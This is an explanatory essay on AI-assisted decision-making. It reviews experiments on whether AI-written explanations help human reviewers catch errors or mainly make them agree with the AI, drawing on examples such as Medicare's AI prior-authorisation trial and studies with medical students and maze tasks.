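# Do AI explanations make people compliant, and what is the human in the loop for?

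## What explanations and human reviewers are supposed to do

In AI-assisted decision-making, software recommends a decision and a person accepts or overrides it. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts all use some version of it. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) write in the editorial *Humans in the Loop* that early expert systems, such as the 1970s medical program MYCIN, were designed to keep human intervention to a minimum. After some well-known failures, including unsafe cancer advice from IBM's Watson Health, developers turned towards systems that combine machine efficiency with human judgement. Many of these systems also give a reason for each recommendation, which is meant to help the person notice when the software is wrong. Researchers and lawyers disagree about whether the reasons help with that, and about what the person is there to do.

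In January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, launched a trial called WISeR in six states, where doctors had to seek approval before giving certain treatments. Private contractors used AI to review the requests and make initial decisions, and a licensed clinician had to sign off before any formal denial, according to *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, from the trade outlet PYMNTS. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, counts more than 20,000 denials by two contractors in the first three months, and points out that the contractors earned money from requests they denied.

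Little is public about the contractors' software, so this example is hypothetical. A clinician opens a request for a back procedure and sees a recommendation to deny it because there is no record that the patient tried physical therapy. That explanation might prompt her to check the file, where she finds the therapy notes and overrides the denial. Or she might sign because it sounds like a good reason. Experiments could show which happens more often. But even if they also showed that the software makes fewer mistakes alone than with the clinician, someone would still have to decide whether to require her signature, and the number of mistakes would settle that only if her sole purpose were to prevent them.

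### The terms

The clinician in this story is the reviewer, the person who sees the AI's advice and makes or approves the decision. The patient is the affected person, whom the decision concerns. An explanation is anything the system shows with its advice as a reason for it, such as highlighted words, a written rationale or a chain of reasoning. This definition is broad. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues asked lay participants to decide on loan applications, each with six facts such as the borrower's income and credit score. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation. One group also saw scores for how much each fact mattered to the model, and another saw the model's predictions of the financial result of lending and of refusing. Both additions count as explanations, although a predicted loss doesn't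 show how the model arrived at it.

Reviewers and affected people need explanations for different reasons. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), recommends that systems give their operators a clear rationale so they can judge whether the underlying logic is sound. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says the affected person should be told how and why the outcome came about and have a chance to make representations. The reviewer needs an explanation that exposes mistakes before the decision, while the patient, who usually reads hers afterwards, needs one she can understand and dispute. The same text can work for one and fail the other. For example, "No trial of physical therapy" may lead a busy clinician to agree without checking, yet it gives the patient the claim she has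 to rebut.

A human is in the loop when a person must act before the AI's output takes effect. The law review article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term slightly more widely, as any individual involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. The definition deliberately leaves out effectiveness, so a clerk who approves everything still counts. Legislators often want more than this. Under the UK provision *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, a decision with "no meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated. For human involvement to be meaningful in law, the reviewer must really be able to influence the decision. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* interprets this as influence before the decision takes effect, with authority to change the outcome. EDPS goes further and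 reserves "meaningful" for oversight that improves the quality of the decisions. This assumes the reviewer is there to improve decisions, so one who treated a patient with respect but changed nothing would not qualify.

An override is a reviewer's decision against the AI's advice. Overreliance means accepting the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists, including experienced ones, read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Discernment is the ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. It is different from agreeing with the AI more or less often. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis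 (2026) argue that people who follow a highly accurate system in every case will score well but are merely complying with it.

Agreement is also hard to interpret because the clinician might have refused the request anyway, in which case her signature does not show that she relied on the software. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person ends up choosing the AI's answer when her own answer differs from it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) similarly separates people who keep a right first answer despite wrong advice from people who switch from a wrong answer to a right one. Both methods require the reviewer to give an answer before she sees the advice, but many workplaces never collect one, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.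 When the advice appears together with the case, researchers can still measure how often the reviewer's final answer is right when the AI is right, and how often it is right when the AI is wrong.

### How agreement can raise accuracy

Those two rates are enough to account for the accuracy of the final decisions. Let p be the probability that the AI is right. Let a be the rate at which the reviewer reaches the right final answer when the AI is right, and r the rate at which she reaches it when the AI is wrong. Then:

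final accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

In a yes-or-no decision, a is the share of right advice the reviewer accepts, and r is the share of wrong advice she overrides. With more than two options, r can be lower than the share of wrong advice she overrides, because she may reject one wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, so p = 0.80. The reviewer accepts 90% of its correct advice and catches 40% of its errors, so a = 0.90 and r = 0.40. Accuracy is 0.72 + 0.08, or 80%, the same as the AI alone. If adding an explanation raises a to 0.95 and lowers r to 0.30, accuracy becomes 0.76 + 0.06, or 82%.

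| Per 100 cases | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 72 | 76 |
| Right advice, overridden | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice, overridden | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 12 | 14 |
| Right final decisions | 80 | 82 |
| Agreement with the AI | 84 | 90 |

Accuracy has risen by two points, but the reviewer now catches six errors instead of eight. Whether her discernment has got worse depends on the measure. She used to be right in 8 of 16 overrides and is now right in 6 of 10, which looks like an improvement. But she used to accept right advice 30 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and that gap has shrunk to 25. We can safely conclude only that higher average accuracy does not show discernment.

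Schoeffer and colleagues consider the limiting case of a reviewer who cannot tell right advice from wrong and so accepts the same share of each. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, her expected accuracy is 62% if she accepts 70% of the advice, 74% if she accepts 90%, and 80% if she accepts everything. An explanation that did nothing but raise her acceptance rate from 70% to 90% would add 12 points of accuracy, and researchers who measured only accuracy would count it a success. The better the AI, the more easily extra agreement can outweigh missed errors in the average. By the formula, a one-point rise in a adds as much accuracy as a four-point rise in r when p = 0.80, and as much as a 19-point rise in r when p = 0.95.

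The average also weights all mistakes equally. In the invented example, the explanation prevents four needless overrides but lets through two more of the AI's errors. If an uncaught error does more than twice the harm of a needless override, the explanation makes things worse overall. When a clinician reviews Medicare denials, an uncaught error means a patient is refused treatment she should have had, while a needless override costs the programme money.

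Guo and colleagues separate the two effects in cases where the reviewer's first answers are known. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, and always picks the answer with the better expected result. Compared with this ideal, a real reviewer can lose by following the AI too often or too seldom overall, which they call reliance loss, or by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They then calculate the best score anyone could reach while following the AI as often as the reviewer does. The gap between that score and the reviewer's is the discrimination loss, which is the part relevant to discernment.

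In their framework, an explanation would never change the ideal decision-maker's choice, because it derives from the case and the recommendation, and she already has both. If explanations help real reviewers, it must be because those reviewers do not fully use the information they already have, which is quite plausible for a clinician with a long queue. A fair test of whether explanations help has to compare advice that carries an explanation with the same advice alone, so *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses an experimental design that reveals the prediction and the explanation at separate stages.

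The usual goal is complementary performance, in which the human and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. In the example from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a dengue-screening tool should lead to better diagnoses than the user or the tool would produce separately. By the formula, the pair beats the AI only if the errors the reviewer catches, (1 − p)·r, outnumber the correct recommendations she overrides, p·(1 − a). With p = 0.80 and a = 0.90, she has to catch more than 40% of the AI's errors. With p = 0.95 and the same a, even catching every error would give a final accuracy of 90.5%, below the 95% of the AI alone. Unless such a reviewer learns to override far less often, the case for keeping her has to rest on something other than accuracy.

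### What the human is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely state what the human should do there. They list nine roles, without claiming that the list is complete, and one person may fill several at once:

- Corrective: the person improves the system's decisions by fixing factual errors, fitting a general rule to individual circumstances or countering bias.
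- Resilience: the person takes over, or stops the system, when it breaks down.
- Justificatory: the person gives reasons for the decision and so makes it more legitimate.
- Dignitary: the person protects the dignity of those whom the decision affects.
- Accountability: the person bears the liability or the blame.
- Stand-in: the person's presence shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
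- Friction: the person slows the process down.
- Warm body: the person keeps a job that the machine might otherwise take.
- Interface: the person helps others to deal with the system, for instance by entering their information and translating its jargon.

Corrective and resilience roles are both about catching errors, the purpose most people think of first. Crootof and colleagues illustrate it with MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for benefits fraud. Without any human involvement, it flagged people, sent them questionnaires that often went unread, and then began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. This is only weak evidence for having a reviewer. Agencies do not assign cases to human review at random, so the two groups may have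 differed from the start, and a process that gets 44% of its fraud findings wrong can hardly count as a working safeguard.

A second purpose is to give the affected person something she is owed, and the justificatory and dignitary roles both serve this purpose. Some who hold this view think a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, whereas software would reduce the person to her data. A more modest version is that the human shows respect through actions, such as listening to an objection or taking account of unusual circumstances. Neither version requires the human to be more accurate than the software. Crootof and colleagues allow that a judge might keep a central role in sentencing even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better.

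In the accountability role, the human answers for the outcome. This role responds to the worry about a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems fairly blameable because no one controlled or foresaw what the machine did. It is reasonable, for example, to hold a physician responsible when her software only presents information for her to consider and she has the authority and knowledge to decide. A reviewer who has neither may still take the blame, but this only hides the gap. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls this scapegoating and warns that such arrangements are prone to failures outside the human's control.

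These purposes require different powers. Crootof and colleagues point out that someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to give reasons needs insight into how the machine reached its decision, but doesn't need the power to alter it. Someone who is there only to absorb liability may just need to be present. People also present one purpose as another. A profession that wants to protect its jobs will find it easier to argue that its members catch mistakes. That argument can backfire, because legislators could respond by demanding better software instead, and the human might be the one introducing the errors.

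## The view that explanations mainly make people agree

Critics think explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. A reviewer who is there to catch errors needs explanations that differ when the advice is wrong, and critics think they rarely do. Software that recommends denying a claim will give a reason whether or not the denial is right, and that reason makes the reviewer more willing to approve the denial. On this view, any gain in average accuracy comes from the AI having been right most of the time.

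### Empty reasons

The suspicion that a bad reason can still persuade people is older than explainable AI. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a university photocopier. Some people heard only the request, some also heard that the experimenter was in a rush, and others heard that the experimenter needed to make copies, which is no reason to go first, since everyone at a photocopier needs to make copies. When the experimenter had five pages, 60% agreed to the bare request, 93% to the request with the empty reason and 94% to the one with the real reason.

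People who retell this experiment often leave out the results for the larger request. When the experimenter had twenty pages to copy, 24% agreed to the bare request, 24% to the one with the empty reason, and 42% to the one with the real reason. People seem to have paid attention to the content of the reason when the favour was larger. The experiment therefore supports the critics only for decisions that the reviewer treats as minor, and a reviewer may or may not treat the fortieth file of the afternoon that way.

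Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people tried a prototype that recommended meals and gave no explanation, an empty one or a real one. People reported similar levels of trust with empty and real explanations. But the study was very small, and it relied on people's own reports of trust. To find out whether explanations lead people into mistakes, researchers need advice they know is right in some cases and wrong in others.

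### A fairer test

By 2021 researchers had run many such experiments, in which people who saw an AI's advice with an explanation usually decided better than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed these results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that the AI alone would have done better still. The table gives six of the comparisons they collected. AUC measures how well a set of risk scores separates the cases that turn out badly from the rest, where 1 is a perfect score.

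| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, another study (accuracy) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

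A study of loan defaults fitted the same pattern, and in a study of a quiz game the AI outperformed top players. With the AI that far ahead, even an explanation with no useful content could have raised accuracy simply by making people agree with the AI more often. The only possible exception found was a 2005 experiment on book recommendations, which had not compared explanations with anything simpler.

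Bansal and colleagues therefore set up tasks in which the AI was about as good as the people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. Participants did one of three tasks: judge whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, do the same for 50 book reviews, or answer 20 multiple-choice logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, unaided people had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. On the reviews, participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90% and a larger one for exceeding 95%, so they could not earn either by simply copying the AI.

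One group had no help. Another saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, such as 63%. The remaining groups saw both, plus an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases supporting either the AI's answer alone or both possible answers. An adaptive version added the case for the other answer only when the AI was less confident. In one variant, a member of the research team, rather than the software, chose the highlights. For the LSAT, participants read arguments of a sentence or two, written by people because no software of the time could produce sensible reasons. The team shortened arguments from a preparation book for the right answers and wrote others in the same style for the wrong ones.

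None of the explanations produced significantly higher accuracy than the confidence score alone. On the beer reviews, for example, people scored 82% unaided, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the AI's answer. Highlights picked by a human did no better than those the software picked. People and the AI together outperformed either alone on all three tasks, achieving the complementary performance missing from the earlier studies, but explanations didn't contribute to it. This is a demanding comparison, because a confidence score already gives people some idea of when to be careful. It doesn't show whether explanations would have improved on a recommendation without a confidence score.

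The critics' case depends more on Bansal and colleagues' separate results for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They present this split as a pattern in the averages, without a significance test, so it is weaker evidence than the overall null result. For the LSAT questions, someone had also written the arguments for the wrong answers to match the style of the arguments for the right ones. People did worse with them, which shows how plausible bad reasons affect readers but not how often a real system would produce them.

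On book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate than showing the confidence score did in the cases where the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so they may have trusted the AI less once they had watched it fail on obvious cases. In a sample of written comments, 30% of those who had judged book reviews reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. The suggestion is a guess made after the fact, but if it is right, explanations mainly increase agreement among people who can't easily judge the case for themselves.

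The researchers coded 409 of the same comments, and 138 of those mentioned using the explanation at all. In 29 the person had used it to skim the text faster, and in only 17 to check the AI's reasoning. People still liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive highlights picked by a human called the AI's help useful, against 57% of those who saw only a confidence score, but the group with highlights was no more accurate.

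Bansal and colleagues connected this to the reason for having a human in the loop. Where law or morality requires one, as in medical diagnosis, they raised the worrying possibility that an explanation "simply soothes the experts" and makes them more compliant. No doctors took part in their study, and the crowd workers who judged beer reviews had little professional pride or knowledge to help them resist.

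### When a language model writes the reasons

Since then, language models have made it easy to attach a fluent paragraph of reasons to any recommendation. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested such paragraphs on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 prescribing questions from a bank used in Chinese medical exams, making 3,855 decisions in all. Each question listed five drugs, one of them correct. GPT-4o supplied the advice and was right 73% of the time, while the students scored about 62% on similar questions alone.

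For each question, the student first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely she thought each was to be right. Then she saw the advice, with or without a written rationale, and divided the points again. "Accuracy" here means the share of points she put on the right drug. The payment rule rewarded honest answers, so a student could expect to lose money by pretending to agree with the AI.

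| Share placed on the right drug | Advice alone | Advice with rationale | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| When the AI was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

Since the AI was right in 73% of cases, the overall effect is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about +3.3 points. This is the critics' pattern, and here both the gain when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong are statistically significant. The pattern is sharpest among students who first answered correctly and then received wrong advice. Adding a rationale to that advice lowered the share who ended on the right drug from 35.7% to 21.3%. Among students who started out wrong and received right advice, a rationale raised that share by about as much, from 74.6% to 88.4%. The rationales also made students more confident, whether the AI was right or wrong.

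Khanna and colleagues trace this to the way a language model produces its reasons. The model generates an answer from the facts of the case and then writes a justification for it. The justification uses no further information about the truth, so it should sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong. A human colleague who is unsure will often hesitate or hedge, which alerts the listener to the doubt. A student who takes a model's fluency as a sign that its answer is probably right, as they might with a colleague, will trust it too much.

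They express this with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Suppose a student gives one drug a 30% chance of being right, and then the AI recommends it. She knows that the AI is right 73% of the time and assumes that when it errs it is equally likely to name any of the four wrong drugs. Her new probability should be:

(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27/4) ≈ 0.82

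In the model, a rationale multiplies the weight on the recommended drug, the 0.30 × 0.73 above, by exp(λq), where q is how good the rationale seems and λ is how much the student lets that sway her. If the factor is 2, her probability for that drug rises eight percentage points to 0.90. This increase is unjustified because, by assumption, the rationale carried no information about whether the AI was right. It helps her only if the AI was right, and otherwise hurts her.

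Khanna and colleagues also infer how accurate each student believed the AI to be from how far she changed her answer. Students who saw rationales acted as if the AI were 88% accurate in the cases where it was right, which is 15 points too high, and 79% accurate in the cases where it was wrong. Students who saw no rationale were already at 84% and 76%, so most of the excess trust came with the recommendation itself, and the rationales added only about four and three points.

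Another premise of the model is that rationales for wrong answers are as convincing as rationales for right ones. Khanna and colleagues did not measure this. A rationale for the wrong drug might contain a misread lab value or leave out a symptom, and a reader who knew enough would notice. The results fit the premise, but they fit equally well with the possibility that bad rationales contain visible flaws that fourth-year students miss. In that case, explanations might still help a better-qualified reviewer.

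The size of the harm is also uncertain. Half the students saw a single recommended drug, and for them the loss on wrong advice was 3.1 points, which is not statistically significant. The others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and lost 6.6 points. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty makes explanations more dangerous. But the estimates have standard errors of 2.1 and 2.4 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

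### Persuasion outside the exam room

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures and screens out weak competition entries before expert judges see them. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to one competition, making 3,002 decisions. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation than those without it, and decisions were better in both AI conditions than in the human-only one. The rationales increased compliance further but did not improve decisions more than the recommendations alone, and there were signs that they led evaluators to reject promising but unconventional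 ideas.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier account by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, gives the underlying rates. Evaluators who never saw the AI's recommendation happened to agree with it 54% of the time. Those who saw it agreed 73% of the time, and those who also saw the rationale agreed 75% of the time. So the recommendation had a much bigger effect than the reasons for it, as with the medical students.

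The effect was larger than the two-point average in one kind of case. The screening rules included factual criteria, such as whether the entry had reached the prototype stage, and matters of judgement, such as whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. When GPT-4 failed an entry on a matter of judgement, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they had a rationale to read, but the rationale made no significant difference for factual criteria. The 72 experts behaved like the 156 non-experts. This fits the guess about the book reviews, that reasons are most persuasive when people have little to check them against.

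It is hard to say how many of the additional agreements were mistakes, since nobody knows at the screening stage which ventures will turn out well. Lane and colleagues also found, contrary to the critics' view, that evaluators who clicked around more when the AI had failed an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override the AI, especially when they had a rationale. At least some people seem to have investigated the reasons they were given, although they may have clicked around because they already had doubts.

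*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used tasks with known answers. The 320 online participants predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, or whether a pupil had passed a course, with advice from GPT-4o that was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also read an explanation that the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and had no significant effect on participants' accuracy.

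That much supports the critics, but Marusich and colleagues had also predicted, before collecting any data, that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive, and it didn't. If persuasive writing is what misleads people, an extremely persuasive explanation should do clearly more damage than a neutral one. The researchers found only exploratory evidence that persuasiveness weakened people's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Perhaps the mere presence of a reason matters more than its style, which would make the result more like that of the photocopier experiment. Or perhaps readers discounted the exaggerated language.

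*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment that isolated the effect of explanations by showing them last. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

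| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but not more confident, while the explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. Reviewers who feel surer without being right more often have less reason to go back and check. But this experiment doesn't support the claim that explanations pull people towards errors. When students had disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both after seeing its answer and after seeing the explanation. The 27 participants may have been too few to detect an effect in either direction. People who have just settled on an answer may also be harder to sway than people who see the advice and the reasons together. In the same paper's study of LSAT questions,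 written explanations did raise accuracy.

### Objections

Someone who mainly wants patients to get the right drug could say that the explanations in the Wuhan experiment worked, because their net effect was positive. If the gain from explaining right advice and the loss from explaining wrong advice stayed the same as in the experiment, explanations would improve decisions on average for any AI that is right more than about 44% of the time. Practically every system a hospital would consider buying is that accurate.

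The critics can accept this improvement and still question whether it came from anything more than copying GPT-4o. A student who put all her points on the model's answer every time would have scored about 73%. Adding a rationale raised the students' average from 68.1% to 72.1% when they saw a single recommendation, and from 67.7% to 70.4% when they saw probabilities. Both groups moved closer to the score they could have achieved by copying, but neither exceeded it, just as in the older studies that Bansal and colleagues collected. A hospital that cares only about the average therefore has a reason to provide explanations, but this result gives it little reason to involve the student. The benefit also disappears if a point lost on wrong advice does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a point gained on right advice does good, which is quite possible if the wrong drug is dangerous.

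Another complaint is that the participants were students, whereas a senior doctor who has seen hundreds of patients might spot a bad rationale at once. The best evidence for this is a *Nature Medicine* study, described in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin conditions from pictures. Wrong advice reduced the lay participants' accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with a written explanation. Physicians were much harder to sway. Overall, they improved by 25.8% with a bare prediction and 17.7% with an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. With explanations, their confidence also matched their correctness more closely.

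Expertise probably helps, but it doesn't seem to make people immune. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on testing AI second opinions, summarises work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors. It also cites Jabbour and colleagues, who gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI and found that visual explanations did not undo the harm to their accuracy. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed physicians on dermatology questions, some of which had wrong answers or citations planted in them. Its title indicates that qualified doctors also accept bad advice from a language model, but we can't tell from that alone how much the explanations contributed.

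Skill did not always protect the medical students either. Khanna and colleagues grouped them by how good and how confident their first answers were. Rationales for wrong advice did the most harm to the better students who were unsure of themselves, with a loss of 12.4 points. These students are roughly the kind of people one would want as reviewers. But the groups are small and the analysis is exploratory, so it would be unwise to base a policy on it, including the researchers' proposal to show explanations only to weaker doctors.

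The use of exam questions is a more serious limitation than the use of exam takers. An exam question puts all the relevant facts on the page, and the student can't call the patient or open another file. Most of the experiments above had no equivalent of the therapy notes in the Medicare example. They tested whether a rationale helps people reconsider facts they already have, so they may underestimate how much a rationale could help a reviewer who has other evidence to check and enough time to check it.

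In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether the way researchers usually run these studies is partly responsible for the overreliance they find. Participants typically make a long series of similar decisions with little at stake, and they may become complacent in a way that someone making a single important decision would not. The researchers compared different designs and found indications that the common ones do encourage overreliance. They presented this as a first step and did not estimate how much of the effect it could explain.

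The objection applies more to some of this evidence than to the rest. The workers in the 2021 study spent about 17 seconds on each of 50 reviews. The medical students had a one-hour session with 15 questions and could win money and a donation to patients. The MIT Solve evaluators had a timer counting down two and a half minutes for each entry and a rationale of around 200 words for each criterion, which left little time for careful reading.

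Random assignment partly answers the critics. People with and without explanations went through equally long series of decisions, so boredom alone can't account for a difference between them. It would have to make explanations more persuasive, which is possible, since a tired person may accept the AI's reason instead of working out her own. Long series of similar decisions are also normal in many of the jobs at issue. A clinician who reviews insurance requests all day resembles a participant in these experiments more than she resembles a doctor deliberating over one difficult patient. The results are a poorer guide to how a judge sentences a single defendant.

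### Whether "compliance" is a fair word

In psychology, compliance means doing what someone asks, whether or not one is convinced. The word fits the people at the photocopier, who could only grant or refuse a favour. The medical students were persuaded instead, because the rationales changed their beliefs, which they stated under a payment rule that punished pretending. Persuasion can mislead a person just as thoroughly, but the remedy may differ. Reviewers need time or courage if they sign without believing, but those who sincerely believe a bad argument need a reason to doubt it.

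It is harder to tell whether the MIT Solve evaluators recorded their verdicts out of conviction or haste. In the 2021 study, participants' comments suggest that unthinking obedience was not the norm. More than 70% of participants on each task described taking the AI's view into account, as a starting point or a check on their own answer, rather than mostly following or mostly ignoring it. However, people don't always describe their own habits accurately.

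Explanations sometimes reduce agreement, which the word "compliance" doesn't cover. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words about the job, because they suspected gender bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. The explanation changed how often people agreed with the AI without helping them pick the right cases to override, and critics make the same complaint about explanations that increase agreement.

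*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants played lenders who received an AI's predictions of default risk. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, the lenders were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit. These overrides were mistakes when measured by profit, but it would be unfair to judge the lenders by that measure alone. A lender who gives up some profit to avoid discriminating has understood the explanation and may have made the decision she intended.

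## The view that explanations help people check the AI

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who would need ten minutes to find the way through a large maze can see within seconds whether a route drawn on paper crosses a wall. People who defend explanations think a good one similarly lets a reviewer find an error with less work than redoing the task. They can also account for many of the disappointing experiments, because checking the explanation in those took about as much work as doing the task itself.

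### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. Their model comes from behavioural economics and assumes that people weigh, often without noticing, the effort and time a way of working takes against the money or satisfaction it brings. A reviewer can accept the AI's advice unchecked with almost no effort or time, do the whole task herself, or use the explanation to check the advice. She tends to pick the option with the best balance, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy and quick enough for her to prefer it to accepting the advice unchecked.

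Vasconcelos and colleagues state the model in words, but a simple version in symbols shows how it works. Let B be what a right decision is worth to the reviewer, p the probability that the AI is right, C the cost of doing the task and V the cost of checking the explanation. Assume she always gets the task right when she does it, and that a check always exposes an error, after which she does the task herself. Her options are then worth:

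- accepting unchecked: pB
- doing the task alone: B − C
- checking the explanation: B − V − (1 − p)C

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time (p = 0.80) and a correct answer is worth 10 (B = 10), so accepting its advice unchecked is worth 8 on average. If the task takes a person little effort (C = 1), doing it alone is worth 9, and she won't overrely on the AI even without an explanation. If the task is hard (C = 6), doing it alone is worth only 4, so without an explanation she accepts the advice unchecked. If checking an explanation takes 0.5 units of effort, checking is worth 8.3, slightly better than accepting. If it takes 2 units, checking is worth only 6.8, and she still accepts the advice unchecked.

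Higher stakes give the reviewer more reason to check. If B rises to 20, checking even the harder explanation is worth 16.8, compared with 16 for accepting without checking. A more accurate AI has the opposite effect. With p = 0.95 and B back at 10, accepting is worth 9.5 and checking the easier explanation only 9.2, so a reviewer who behaves as the model assumes will stop checking.

### The maze experiments

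The researchers tested the model with mazes on a screen. Each maze had a start and four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one was correct. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. Half of the 340 participants in the first experiment saw only the suggestion. The other half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

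The table gives differences in overreliance, including some from later experiments. A positive number means people followed wrong suggestions more often in the condition named first. The numbers appear to be log-odds, and are not percentage points. If they are log-odds, 1.74 means the odds of following a wrong suggestion were nearly six times as high without the route.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
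|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs route, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation vs route, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation vs route, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions vs route, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions vs route, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1-cent vs 50-cent bonus, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The route clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, although the researchers had predicted an effect in the medium ones too. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze, and the directions worked no better than no explanation. They didn't increase overreliance either, which counts against the idea that the mere presence of a reason makes people trust the AI. In a small exploratory experiment, the route turned blue once it crossed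 a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

So people can use explanations to catch errors without being forced to think harder. But the researchers designed these explanations so that anyone who looked could see every mistake, such as a line drawn through a wall. When a language model recommends the wrong drug, the mistake isn't that easy to see.

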